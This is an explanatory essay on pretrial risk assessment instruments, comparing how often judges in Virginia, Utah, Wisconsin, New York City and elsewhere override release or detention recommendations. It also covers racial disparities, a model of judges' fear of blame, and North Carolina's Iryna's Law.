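Virginia has used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument in bail decisions since 2005. Feindt's undergraduate thesis, *Detained by Data* (2019), found very little independent research on it and noted that the company behind the tool had produced much of the literature. The main evidence on judges is not independent either. It comes from a trial that Luminosity, a consulting firm, ran with the state, which Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance report in *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (2015).

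The tool scores eight factors, such as pending charges, missed court dates and drug use, and sorts defendants into five risk levels. For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned the state's 29 pretrial agencies to different kinds of training. Officers at some agencies learned to use the Praxis, a grid that combines the risk level with the type of charge and recommends whether to release the defendant and how closely to supervise him. The officer then makes a recommendation to the judge.

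The study covers the year beginning in July 2013 and records both the officer's recommendation and the judge's decision in 26,442 cases. The breakdown below comes from its totals.

| Officer's recommendation | Judge released | Judge did not release | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2,289 | 5,529 | 71% |
| No release | 695 | 17,929 | 4% |

"Release" here means release at the first court appearance on a promise or an unsecured bond. Defendants who had to post money bail count as not released, even if they paid it the same day.

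Judges agreed with officers in 76.5 percent of cases, but that is weak evidence of deference. Officers recommended against release in 70 percent of cases, so a judge who never released anyone would have agreed with them that often. When the two disagreed, the judge was harsher in eight cases out of nine.

Pretrial officers' recommendations already leaned against release. Officers trained on the Praxis grid followed it 80 percent of the time. When they departed from it, they recommended against release 1,993 times and for release 87 times. Together, these figures suggest that the grid favoured release for about 56 percent of defendants, while judges in the same areas released 14.5 percent at first appearance. Pretrial officers do not depend on the legislature for reappointment, so job pressure on judges can't fully explain the pattern, although officers may fear blame themselves or recommend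 what they expect the judge to accept.

State law also pushed judges toward detention. Virginia had statutory presumptions against bail until 2021 (*Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail on Pretrial Release and Public Safety*, 2023), so a judge who overrode an officer's recommendation could have been following the law. But officers worked under the same statutes, so the presumptions explain disagreements only where judges gave them more weight than officers did.

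Recommendations still had some influence. Where agencies had Praxis training, officers recommended release for 38 percent of defendants and judges released 14.5 percent. For the other agencies, the figures were 24 percent and 8.9 percent. The trained agencies had about 14 more release recommendations and six more releases per hundred defendants, but with only 29 agencies, some of the gap could reflect local differences that existed before the trial. Danner and colleagues describe judges as 1.9 times more likely to release in the Praxis areas. That figure is an odds ratio after statistical adjustment, and the release rate itself was about 1.6 times as high.

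Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to lock up young people to affect bail as well as sentencing. The pretrial data do not clearly support this. Among defendants with similar charges and risk levels, age made no detectable difference to whether judges released them. But the pretrial tool, unlike the sentencing one, does not add points for youth. A 20-year-old may be a worse risk than a 40-year-old at the same level, so judges who treated the two alike could still have been showing the younger one some leniency.

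## Do judges elsewhere depart mostly toward detention?

In some places they do, and in others they depart mostly toward release. Judges in four Utah counties set money bail for most defendants with a release recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In Dane County, Wisconsin, the same tool produced release recommendations about as often as in Utah, but judges overrode it mainly to release more people. New York City's judges reject most release recommendations in violent felony cases but few in misdemeanor cases.

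The answer also depends on the method of counting, and above all on how a study treats defendants who get out by paying bail.

### Comparing two rates

Kentucky's overrides could only be harsh, so they can't be used to tell which way judges lean. A fair test needs a place where some defendants are recommended for release and others for detention. Researchers can then compare the harsh override rate (the share of release recommendations that judges override) with the lenient override rate (the share of detention recommendations that they override).

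*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) has some of the best data of this kind, covering 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, and again for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, whatever their other score, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. The judge generally decides from a written report before the hearing, then announces the decision over video in a few minutes.

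| Tool's recommendation | Released before trial | Detained | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode 54 percent of detention recommendations and 12 percent of release recommendations. Because about 85 of every 100 defendants were recommended for release, this amounted to about 10 harsh overrides and 8 lenient ones per 100 cases. Judges therefore seem to lean slightly toward detention if we count overrides, but strongly toward release if we compare override rates.

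The rates can also mislead because judges who release most defendants will tend to have a high lenient override rate, regardless of their opinion of the tool. Suppose a judge never looked at the tool and released 83 percent of defendants, the city's actual figure, by drawing lots. That judge would detain 17 percent of the people with a release recommendation and release 83 percent of those with a detention recommendation, so the lenient override rate would be nearly five times the harsh one.

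The real judges' departure rates of 12 and 54 percent are both lower than the lottery's, so the judges agreed with the tool more often than they would have by chance. They also seem to have responded to the recommendation itself, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

Subtracting lenient overrides from harsh ones gives a cleaner measure of overall severity. Each harsh override detains someone who would have been released under the tool's recommendations, and each lenient override releases someone who would have been detained, so the difference equals the tool's release rate minus the judges' release rate. Here the tool's rate was 84.5% and the judges' was 82.8%, a difference of about 2 people per 100, although the judges departed from the tool's recommendation for about 18 people in every 100.

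Among the people judges detained against a recommendation to release, 13 percent were homeless and 52 percent were on probation or parole. Among those they released as recommended, the figures were 3 and 18 percent.

Some of these harsh overrides also had another official's support. Pretrial officers in the city can recommend departing from the tool, and they did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always toward detention. A rough calculation from the figures that Angelova and colleagues report suggests that judges detained about 40 percent of defendants when an officer objected to a release recommendation, and 9 percent when no officer objected. The officers presumably objected in the more worrying cases, so the gap overstates their influence. Still, in about three in ten harsh overrides in this city, the judge agreed with an officer's recommendation rather than the tool's.

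### When defendants pay bail

All these figures count a defendant as released if he got out before trial by any means, including paying bail. Albright's work on Kentucky instead treats money bail as harsh.

A recount on that basis reverses the result. Of the 28,208 people released as the tool recommended, 32 percent, or about 9,000, had to pay. Counting them as harsh overrides raises the harsh rate from 12 to 40 percent. Of the 3,142 defendants given lenient overrides, 82 percent had money bail set, and only about 530 got out without having to pay. Counting only those 530 cuts the lenient rate from 54 to 9 percent. The recount gives 34 harsh overrides and between one and two lenient ones per 100 cases.

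The same decisions thus support opposite conclusions. Neither count is wrong, but each reduces three options to two. Affordable bail is milder than a detention recommendation and stricter than a release recommendation, yet the second count treats it as agreement in the former case and the first count does so in the latter. The city's judges often chose this middle option. At least 28 percent of defendants with a release recommendation, and at least 44 percent of those with a detention recommendation, got bail and paid it.

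Angelova and colleagues defend the simpler split by arguing that judges set low bail to release people and high bail to detain them. If so, whether someone is released or detained is a fair guide to what the judge wanted, but only to the extent that judges can predict who will be able to pay.

### The same tool in Utah and Wisconsin

Two randomized trials of the PSA avoid some of this trouble, because both record the judge's order and count money bail as harsh. In each, researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the tool's output. The stricter recommendation could be money bail rather than detention, so a lenient override here means releasing someone without money bail despite that recommendation.

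*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports 948 cases from the Wisconsin trial, held in Dane County, in which the judge saw the recommendation. The judge overrode 70 of 613 release recommendations (11 percent) and 162 of 335 recommendations for money bail (48 percent). That is 7 harsh overrides and 17 lenient ones per 100 cases, so this court leaned toward release by both rate and count.

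In the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four counties, judges instead departed mostly toward cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges who saw the tool imposed cash bail against a release recommendation in 46.1 percent of cases, and released against a stricter recommendation in 5.6 percent. If these are shares of all cases, as they appear to be, judges overrode about 72 percent of release recommendations and 16 percent of the stricter ones.

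The tool produced a release recommendation for 65 percent of defendants in Dane County and about 64 percent in Utah, but judges released 74 percent without money bail in Dane County and only 24 percent in Utah. A general reaction to this tool therefore cannot explain why judges override toward detention.

Judges' decisions often differed from the tool's recommendation even when they had not seen it. Researchers calculated the recommendation for those cases too, so the two could be compared. In Utah, the decision differed from the recommendation in 57.7 percent of cases when the judge could not see it and 51.7 percent when the judge could. In Dane County, the figures were 30.1 and 24.5 percent. Showing judges the recommendation removed only about a tenth of the disagreement in Utah and about a fifth in Dane County, and it did not change the direction of the disagreement.

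So most overrides in these trials seem to reflect ordinary local practice, which differs from the local guidelines, more than a response to particular advice. Judges may see it differently. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey across 30 jurisdictions in which 80 percent of judges reported that the PSA "always" or "often" informs their release decisions.

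It is hard to say why Utah's practice was so much stricter. One difference is that Dane County's judges decided at a hearing, while Utah's decided from a file, without giving the defendant or a defence lawyer a chance to speak. Utah's judges saw the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two that almost always came from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they chose to look up.

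That fits Kentucky, where judges decide by telephone, and the mid-Atlantic city, where they usually decide before the hearing and often set money bail. But the four places also differ in their laws, defendants and bail customs. New York City's judges are strict with some defendants even though they hold hearings.

### New York City, charge by charge

New York's tool, the Release Assessment, predicts only whether a person will return to court. This fits state law, which bars judges from setting bail on the grounds that a defendant is dangerous. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88 percent of defendants and recommended against it for 9 percent. For the small group in between, it recommended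 considering all options.

In violent felony cases, judges overrode 70 percent of release recommendations, and they granted release on recognizance in 4 percent of cases where the tool recommended against it. Those rates were 49 and 11 percent in other felony cases, and 17 and 25 percent in misdemeanor cases. The rate of lenient overrides was therefore higher than the rate of strict ones only in misdemeanor cases.

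These figures count supervised release as a departure from a release recommendation, even though the defendant goes home. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges chose supervised release 29 percent of the time and bail or detention 41 percent. Counting only bail and detention as harsh lowers the harsh override rate for these cases from 70 to 41 percent. The definition also lowers the lenient override rate, because supervised release counts as agreement when the tool recommends against release on recognizance.

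The seriousness of the charge is a poor reason for these overrides if the aim is to get people back to court. Defendants facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to return, and the tool already requires a higher score before it recommends releasing them. Yet judges released on recognizance only 39 percent of such defendants with a perfect score, although 96 percent of people with that score attend every court date. Judges followed 11 percent of release recommendations for weapons charges, compared with 48 percent for assault.

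Two explanations would fit this pattern well, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Judges may be concerned about new crimes, which the tool does not measure and the law does not allow as a ground for bail. They may also be following the statute's list of factors they must consider, which since 2022 has included a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged offence caused "serious harm".

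Judges' decisions varied by borough as well as by charge. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72 percent of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39 and 43 percent. Bronx judges were also the most willing to release people when the tool recommended against it, doing so in half of such misdemeanor cases. These boroughs share a tool and a state law. Goh and colleagues suggest that the policies of each borough's district attorney may account for some of the difference, since prosecutors ask for bail and judges often follow their requests.

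New York's judges also may not have been overriding the recommendation. They received it, but the records do not show whether they considered it before deciding. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews in four large courts, which suggest that judges use scores selectively and cite them to justify punitive decisions. If that is common, some decisions that match a detention recommendation are also ones the judge would have made without it.

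### When the recommendation itself is strict

In all of the places above, most defendants were recommended for release, but Bechtel and colleagues studied a large southeastern county where pretrial officers recommended detention for 78 percent of 8,486 people in 2017 and 2018. Judges overrode 3,635 of those 6,619 detention recommendations (55 percent) and 352 of the 1,867 release recommendations (19 percent). For every 100 cases, there were about 43 lenient overrides and 4 harsh ones.

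Officers considered the PSA when making these recommendations but didn't have to follow it. The county's grid of release conditions had no option for detention, so officers who wanted to recommend it had to add it themselves. They recommended detention even for 53 percent of the people with the lowest possible risk score for a new arrest. Judges who rejected this advice were often closer to the risk score than the officers were.

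Virginia's judges, by contrast, almost never overrode their officers' recommendations against release. The difference is probably due in part to how release was measured. Virginia's figures leave out anyone who had to post bail, whereas Bechtel and colleagues record whether the judge released the person, without distinguishing between conditions of release.

Strictness can also be built into the recommendation itself, where it is less visible. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* compared the grids of 29 Indiana counties, which give heavy weight to the charge. If judges comply at typical rates, risk assessments probably explain only 20 to 36 percent of the variation in these counties' decisions. A judge there may appear to follow recommendations closely because the grid is already strict about serious charges, whereas New York's judges add that strictness themselves.

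The table puts the two-sided evidence together. For the southeastern county, the recommendations are the officers'.

| Place | What counts as release | Recommended for release | Released by judges | Harsh override rate | Lenient override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Getting out by any means | 85% | 83% | 12% | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, recounted | Getting out without money bail | 85% | 51% | 40% | 9% |
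| Dane County, Wisconsin | Order without money bail | 65% | 74% | 11% | 48% |
| Four Utah counties | Order without money bail | 64% | 24% | 72% | 16% |
| Southeastern county | Judge's decision to release | 22% | 61% | 19% | 55% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | 79% | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| New York City, other felonies | Release on recognizance | 77% | 42% | 49% | 11% |
| New York City, misdemeanors | Release on recognizance | 92% | 78% | 17% | 25% |

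The lenient override rate is higher than the harsh rate in every row where judges released more than 60 percent of defendants, and lower in every row where they released about half or fewer. The judge in the example who draws lots would produce the same pattern. Comparing the two rates mostly shows how often a court releases people, so it provides only weak evidence that judges are softer than the tool or that they especially distrust its release recommendations.

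So it is not true everywhere that judges override toward detention at a higher rate than toward release. But where a tool recommends release for about three-quarters of defendants or more, judges release fewer people than it recommends. This is true in Kentucky, in New York for all three types of charge, and in the mid-Atlantic city, although the difference in that city is very small if paid bail counts as release.

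Even this claim partly reflects how often the tools recommend release. If a tool recommends releasing 90 percent of people, judges can raise the release rate by at most 10 percentage points but can lower it by up to 90. At around 65 percent, judges have room to move either way, and those in Utah and Dane County moved in opposite directions.

### Race and harsh overrides

Studies that examine race tend to find that harsh overrides fall more heavily on Black defendants. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) examined a large southeastern county that had adopted Virginia's pretrial tool and found little evidence that detention became shorter or release without money bail more common. Judges agreed with the tool in less than half of cases, according to Bechtel and colleagues. They often replaced its recommendation with something more punitive,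 frequently money bail, and did so particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

Copp and colleagues also linked these departures to higher rates of pretrial misconduct, which fits poorly with the idea that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. The table excludes the county because the summary figure for agreement combines harsh and lenient overrides.

New York's tool recommended release for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white defendants charged with violent felonies. Judges followed those recommendations for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues accounted for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9.

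Much of the gap, then, came from judges penalising a record or an unstable address that the tool had already counted. The remaining nine points could reflect bias or case details missing from the data, which, for instance, give only broad categories of charge, including one that combines robbery with homicide.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges with one another in a study from the research institute RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* They found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who followed the recommendations more. A judge's age, previous occupation and district predicted some of the variation, but half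 of the variation remained unexplained by anything the researchers could observe about the judge.

Disparity can also come from the officers who make recommendations to judges. In the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, officers recommended detention for 80 percent of people of colour and 66 percent of white people. Judges detained far fewer of both groups, 41 and 28 percent, but the gap of about 14 points remained.

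An analysis summarised in Federal Probation (2024), a journal of the federal courts, found that racial disparity in federal officers' detention recommendations fell by 75 percent between 2004 and 2024, with a sustained drop after the federal risk tool came into full use in 2011. This suggests that a tool can make recommendations more even, but it does not show whether federal judges override those recommendations evenly.

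*Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (Zottola et al., 2023) also tests whether the format of a risk result affects people's release recommendations, and whether that effect differs by the defendant's race. Such an effect would matter for Kentucky, where judges heard only a label such as "moderate". But this experiment, too, studied how people make recommendations, not how judges override them.

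### Harris County and Lucas County

Garrett and Monahan note that before Harris County, Texas, reformed its misdemeanor bail system, decisions departed from the pretrial agency's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. This often-cited harsh override rate is close to Utah's, but there is no corresponding lenient rate for Harris County.

Under a 2019 settlement, the county now releases most people arrested for misdemeanors promptly on unsecured bail, without making them wait for a hearing, according to the ODonnell Monitor (2026), which oversees compliance. Cases that may involve a risk to the public, such as repeat drunk driving, family violence and earlier bond violations, still go to a hearing, where defendants have lawyers.

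*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 hearings from 2020 to 2025 and found that magistrates granted release on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, in 17.5 percent. The other 82.5 percent can't be counted as harsh overrides, because the data contain no recommendations for magistrates to override. The easiest cases also never reach a hearing, so these figures cover only the harder ones.

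The Harris County data do show that decisions depend heavily on the magistrate. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, magistrates' decisions agreed with their own earlier ones 76 percent of the time, but with other magistrates' decisions only about 55 percent of the time. Short sets of rules, using facts such as age, pending cases and past bond revocations, could reproduce most magistrates' decisions, but the rules differed from one magistrate to the next. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A single tool advising both would almost have to seem too harsh to one and too lenient to the other.

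In Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, missed court dates and new arrests before trial both fell after the county adopted the PSA, according to an analysis of jail bookings that Bechtel and colleagues cite. That is encouraging for the tool, but defendants' behaviour after release does not show whether judges overrode it more often to release people or to detain them.

### New Jersey

New Jersey is the best-known state where reform seems to have worked as its designers hoped. At the start of 2017, it nearly eliminated money bail and began using the PSA statewide, and its jail population fell steeply during the reform period. We would not expect that decline if judges everywhere resisted recommendations to release.

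One explanation is that New Jersey changed the law as well as the advice judges receive. Its judges lost the middle option between release and detention, money bail, which judges in Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city used heavily. To keep someone in jail until trial, a prosecutor generally has to request detention and justify it at a hearing, much as in Illinois since 2023. This takes more work and involves more people than in Kentucky, where a judge could override a release recommendation by setting bail over the telephone.

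Police and prosecutors may deserve some of the credit instead. The reform encouraged police to issue a summons, which lets the person go home, rather than seek a warrant that leads to jail. The jail population had also begun to fall before 2017. If fewer people reached jail in the first place, its population could fall even if judges often overrode recommendations.

Judges' job security is another possible explanation. New Jersey's governor appoints the state's trial judges with the consent of the state senate, and a judge who is reappointed after seven years has tenure until age 70. Voters therefore can't remove a judge for releasing the wrong person, and a judge with tenure no longer needs the governor's reappointment.

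Appointment alone does not seem to be enough to keep judges from favoring detention, since Virginia's legislature chooses the state's judges and their overrides lean heavily toward detention. But Virginia's judges need the legislature to reappoint them when their terms end, so the two systems do not give judges the same protection.

New Jersey introduced most of these changes at once, so statewide totals cannot separate their effects. It would be more informative to compare the same New Jersey judges before and after they receive tenure, while the law, the tool and the prosecutors stay the same. If job security is what matters, these judges should become more willing to follow release recommendations after tenure.

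## Why would a judge be blamed more for a release than for a detention?

Tenure can change a judge's decisions only if one kind of mistake threatens the job more than the other. A mistaken release is probably the greater threat, because when a released defendant commits a crime, there is a victim and a dated court record with the judge's name on it. When a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nothing happens that anyone could report. The blame asymmetry is the difference in expected blame between these two mistakes.

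### William Horton and the 1988 election

The case people most often cite for this fear is that of William Horton, who was let out of prison for a home visit rather than released on bail. Horton and two other men were serving life sentences without parole for the first-degree murder of a 17-year-old gas station worker, who was stabbed to death in a 1974 robbery in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Massachusetts prisons at the time allowed some prisoners short home visits, called furloughs. Horton had returned from nine of these when he left for a weekend in June 1986 and did not come back. In April 1987, in Maryland, he pistol-whipped and stabbed a man and raped the man's fiancée.

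Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, was the Democratic candidate for president the next year. The furlough programme had begun under a Republican governor in 1972, and prison officials approved individual furloughs, but in 1976 Dukakis had refused to sign a bill that would have excluded first-degree murderers. His opponent, George H. W. Bush, repeatedly brought up Horton in speeches, and a group supporting Bush ran a television advertisement that showed Horton's police photograph and called him "Willie", a name he says he never used. Jesse Jackson, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, accused its makers of exploiting fears of Black criminals. Members of both parties later agreed that the advertisement had badly hurt Dukakis.

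The programme's overall record did little to protect him. About 1,160 Massachusetts prisoners went on furlough in 1987 and five escaped, a rate of 0.4 percent. Twenty-three other states allowed furloughs for people convicted of first-degree murder.

Horton's furlough involved no bail judge or risk tool. He was a convicted murderer, whereas a defendant at a bail hearing is awaiting trial, often for something minor. Still, his name became shorthand for a fear that any official with the power to release people might have, that one release in a thousand will lead to violence and end the official's career. If anything, a bail judge is more exposed to blame than Dukakis was, because the judge personally orders the release. But few voters could name a local bail judge, and most pretrial misconduct never makes the news.

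### The mistake that leaves no record

Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, argues that judges bear sole responsibility for releases that go wrong, which are likely to reach the front page, while mistaken detentions stay hidden from the public and from the judges themselves. Milder mistakes stay hidden too, such as setting bail that a family can barely afford or ordering an electronic monitor for someone who did not need one.

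Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants who each have a 10 percent chance of misconduct if released, and releases half of them. About ten of the 100 people released will miss court or be arrested again, and court records will identify each of them. About 90 of the 100 people in jail would have done neither, but no record can show which 90, because they were never released. Any of the 100 can say he would have come back to court. Even an acquittal doesn't settle the matter, because a person who is innocent of the charge might still have missed the hearing.

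Researchers can detect needless detention across large groups of defendants. Gouldin cites Justice Department estimates that up to two-thirds of people in jail awaiting trial pose no significant risk to the community and a low risk of flight. Critics can use such an estimate to argue against a policy, but an individual defendant can't use it to show that the judge was wrong to jail him.

Stevenson and Doleac describe a common belief that a release followed by a new crime loses a judge votes, while jailing a harmless person may pass unnoticed. They call it a belief, and whether it drives judges' decisions is a separate question. The difference in visibility would also matter to a judge who cared nothing for public opinion. Judges get little feedback about releases that go well, as Gouldin notes, and none about what a detained person would have done. A judge who learns mainly from failures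 could, in good faith, come to overestimate the danger of release. That would also produce harsh overrides, and they would look much like overrides made from fear of blame.

Needless detention occasionally becomes a public scandal. Kalief Browder spent three years in New York's Rikers Island jail awaiting trial, and the musician Jay-Z promoted a documentary about him. But according to Gouldin, the film dealt with a range of failures across the criminal justice system. It is much harder to find examples of public anger at a particular judge for detaining someone.

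### The judge's calculation

Albright models the argument with a judge who cares only about damage to his reputation. The judge either releases a defendant without money bail or sets bail.

If the judge requires no money, the expected cost is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. If the judge sets bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail, so the expected cost is the chance of that multiplied by the blame for a detention. The defendant may also pay, get out and commit a crime. The model assumes that nobody blames the judge in that case, because setting bail now looks like the right call. The judge therefore sets bail when:

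*chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that bail leads to detention × blame for detention*

Suppose a judge receives 10 units of blame for a release that ends in misconduct and 1 for a detention, and half of defendants given bail are detained because they cannot pay it. The expected blame for setting bail is then 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. For releasing a defendant with a 5 percent chance of misconduct, it is 0.05 × 10, also 0.5. Above 5 percent, the judge can expect less blame for setting bail, even though a defendant just above that threshold is almost 95 percent likely to behave. If both outcomes brought equal blame, the judge would set bail only if the risk exceeded 50 percent.

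The figures of 10 and 1 are invented, but a 5 percent threshold would be very strict in practice. In New York City, even defendants with a perfect score on the city's tool miss a court date about 4 percent of the time. A judge with this threshold would set money bail for nearly everyone with a lower score.

Real judges probably don't treat all misconduct alike, however, because a missed hearing brings them little trouble and a murder could bring a great deal. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crime that would bring the judge 1,000 units of blame adds one unit of expected blame, twice the expected blame for setting bail in the example. A judge could therefore agree completely with the tool that a defendant is low risk and still set bail to avoid the small chance of severe blame.

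In the model, a judge also sets bail more readily when defendants can easily pay it, because setting it makes the judge look cautious and hardly anyone stays in jail. If only one defendant in ten cannot pay, the expected blame for setting bail falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the threshold for setting it falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. This might help explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city so often set bail that defendants could pay.

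That result depends heavily on the assumption that bail protects the judge completely, and one of Albright's examples counts against it. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Suppose that misconduct by someone who has paid bail harms the judge by 4 units instead of none, and that people who pay are as likely to misbehave as anyone else. The threshold in the original example then rises from 5 percent to 6.25 percent. The judge still sets bail even when the risk is low, but bail protects the judge somewhat less.

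Abolishing money bail would have a larger effect. In Illinois, which has abolished it, a judge who does not want to release a defendant must detain him. The chance of detention is then 100 percent, which doubles the threshold in the example to 10 percent, so a judge with the same fears would release more people.

### Is some of the imbalance justified?

Almost everyone considers a murder much worse than a week in jail. If a violent crime does 100 times as much harm as a spell in jail, it makes sense to detain anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of committing one. So it is reasonable to blame a judge more for releasing someone who commits a violent crime than for detaining someone who wouldn't have, provided the blame is in proportion to the harm each decision does.

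Gouldin explains that federal and state statutes make release on recognizance the default and require judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that are sufficient. But judges often leave the defendant out of the "community" whose safety they are protecting, so they give little weight to a loss of liberty that seems small compared with a possible crime.

Detention can do a lot of harm. It can make guilty pleas more likely, as it did in Harris County, and Gouldin writes that people can lose their jobs and housing after even a short time in jail. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that people jailed before trial are also more likely to commit crimes later. Some of that difference could arise because judges detain riskier people, so simply comparing them with people who were released could overstate the harm.

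If detention does cause some later crime, it partly defeats its own purpose. Suppose a judge detains 100 people who each have a 1 percent chance of committing a violent crime before trial, which prevents one crime on average. If losing a job or a home makes each of them one percentage point more likely to commit such a crime afterwards, detention also causes one. The two crimes would do equal harm, but the public would connect only the one before trial with a bail decision. The judge's incentives therefore differ from society's even if we care only about victims of crime and not about defendants.

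Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in 2014, along with new policies and training for magistrates and judges. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) used 93,950 cases from 2012 to 2015 to compare outcomes after the change with those predicted from earlier trends. The county jailed fewer people than predicted, and fewer cases ended in guilty pleas or convictions. The study found no sign that more defendants missed court or picked up new charges, although a larger share of defendants now faced felony charges.

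This evidence is only suggestive, because other things changed in the county at the same time. Most of the change in release conditions also came at the first hearing, before staff had completed the PSA report, so the tool cannot have had much to do with it. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra release carries a serious risk to the public.

Killings by people on release must be rare. The Mecklenburg study covers about 23,500 cases a year, and Charlotte's police recorded 111 homicides in 2024. Even if people awaiting trial had committed all of them, which is certainly false, there would be about one killing for every 210 cases. This upper limit is rough because the years don't match, and it excludes other violent crime, but it gives an idea of how many people a court would have to jail to prevent one death if it could not tell which of them would kill.

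Courts can tell, to some extent, which defendants are far more dangerous than average, and a low threshold for detaining those defendants is easy to defend. Fear of blame is harder to defend as a reason to set bail for a shoplifter with a steady job, whose most likely violation is a missed hearing.

Voters can only weigh the mistakes they hear about, so a judge who responds faithfully to public anger will give too little weight to the harms of detention. This holds even on the reasonable view that voters are entitled to remove an elected judge whose releases they dislike, and that blame is how they express their priorities.

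### The killing of Iryna Zarutska

On August 22, 2025, Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old refugee from the war in Ukraine, took a light-rail train home from her job at a Charlotte pizzeria. A few minutes into the ride, the man sitting behind her stabbed her to death with a pocketknife. They had not spoken. Police quickly arrested Decarlos Brown Jr., 34, and prosecutors charged him with murder. Evaluations have since found him unfit to stand trial in both state and federal court, so no jury has considered whether he is guilty.

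Brown finished a prison sentence for armed robbery in 2020, and his mother said he was then diagnosed with schizophrenia. In January 2025, The Assembly reports, he repeatedly called 911 from a hospital because he believed a "man-made" material inside him was controlling his body. Police arrested him for misusing the emergency line, a misdemeanor. Magistrate Teresa Stokes released him without bail on a written promise to return to court.

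The magistrate followed the county's risk formula, which recommended release on a written promise even after taking account of Brown's earlier convictions. The case was borderline, but with a slightly higher score the formula would still have recommended release without bail, in the care of a designated person or organisation. It is unclear whether the formula was the PSA. When Redcross and colleagues studied the county a decade earlier, magistrates made their decisions before the PSA report was ready.

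Jailing Brown in January would almost certainly not have prevented the killing seven months later. The longest sentence he could have received for the 911 calls was 45 days. The magistrate also could not start proceedings to commit him to a psychiatric hospital, although the police could. In July a district judge ordered an evaluation of whether Brown was fit to stand trial. He did not turn up, and court records show no attempt to bring him in.

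Very little of this affected the public response. The transit authority released video of the attack on September 5, and millions of people watched it. Four days later, ten Republican members of Congress asked the county's chief district judge to have Stokes removed. The Washington Times reports that they relied on a state law that allows a magistrate's removal for "willful and persistent failure" to perform the duties of the office. Destin Hall, the Republican speaker of the state House, said that Stokes had obviously been "asleep at the wheel". Marcia Morey, a Democratic legislator and former chief district judge, asked why critics were not directing some of their scorn at the police officers, who had encountered Brown during an obvious mental health crisis and could have tried to have him committed.

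North Carolina appoints its magistrates, so voters could not have removed Stokes. Members of Congress and the leaders of the state legislature still criticised her by name for what The Assembly supposes was one of dozens of routine decisions that day. Her case suggests that blame depends on what the defendant later does, even if the decision was ordinary and the alternative would not have helped. One case cannot show how often this happens or whether other magistrates became stricter as a result.

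### Iryna's Law

The state legislature passed a law named after Zarutska within five weeks of her death. According to Carolina Journal, the vote was 28 to 8 in the Senate and 81 to 31 in the House, where Hall blamed "activist judges and magistrates" for releasing dangerous criminals. The governor signed the law on October 3, and most of the bail provisions took effect on December 1, 2025.

According to *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2025), the law abolished release on a written promise and created a category of violent offences for which courts must presume that the defendant should stay in jail. If a magistrate or judge releases such a defendant, they must require a secured bond (a form of money bail) and, in some cases, house arrest. Defendants with at least three convictions above the most minor level in the past ten years can no longer receive the two mildest remaining forms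 of release. In both kinds of case, an official who authorises release must explain in writing why the conditions are appropriate.

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason for refusing to follow a recommendation to release, whereas North Carolina now requires officials to give a reason for releasing someone the legislature considers dangerous. North Carolina's chief justice also gained the power to suspend magistrates. In Albright's model, the North Carolina changes increase the penalty for a bad release. If the threat of suspension doubled that penalty from 10 units to 20, the judge in the first example would start setting bail at a risk of 2.5 percent instead of 5.

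Most of the new bail rules would have made little difference in Brown's case. Misusing 911 is not on the list of violent offences, and The Assembly found that his convictions were too old to trigger the rule on repeat offenders. A magistrate could still have released him on an unsecured bond. The provision most likely to have helped requires officials to order a psychiatric examination for any defendant they reasonably believe is dangerous to himself or others. The legislature postponed that provision by a year, to December 1, 2026.

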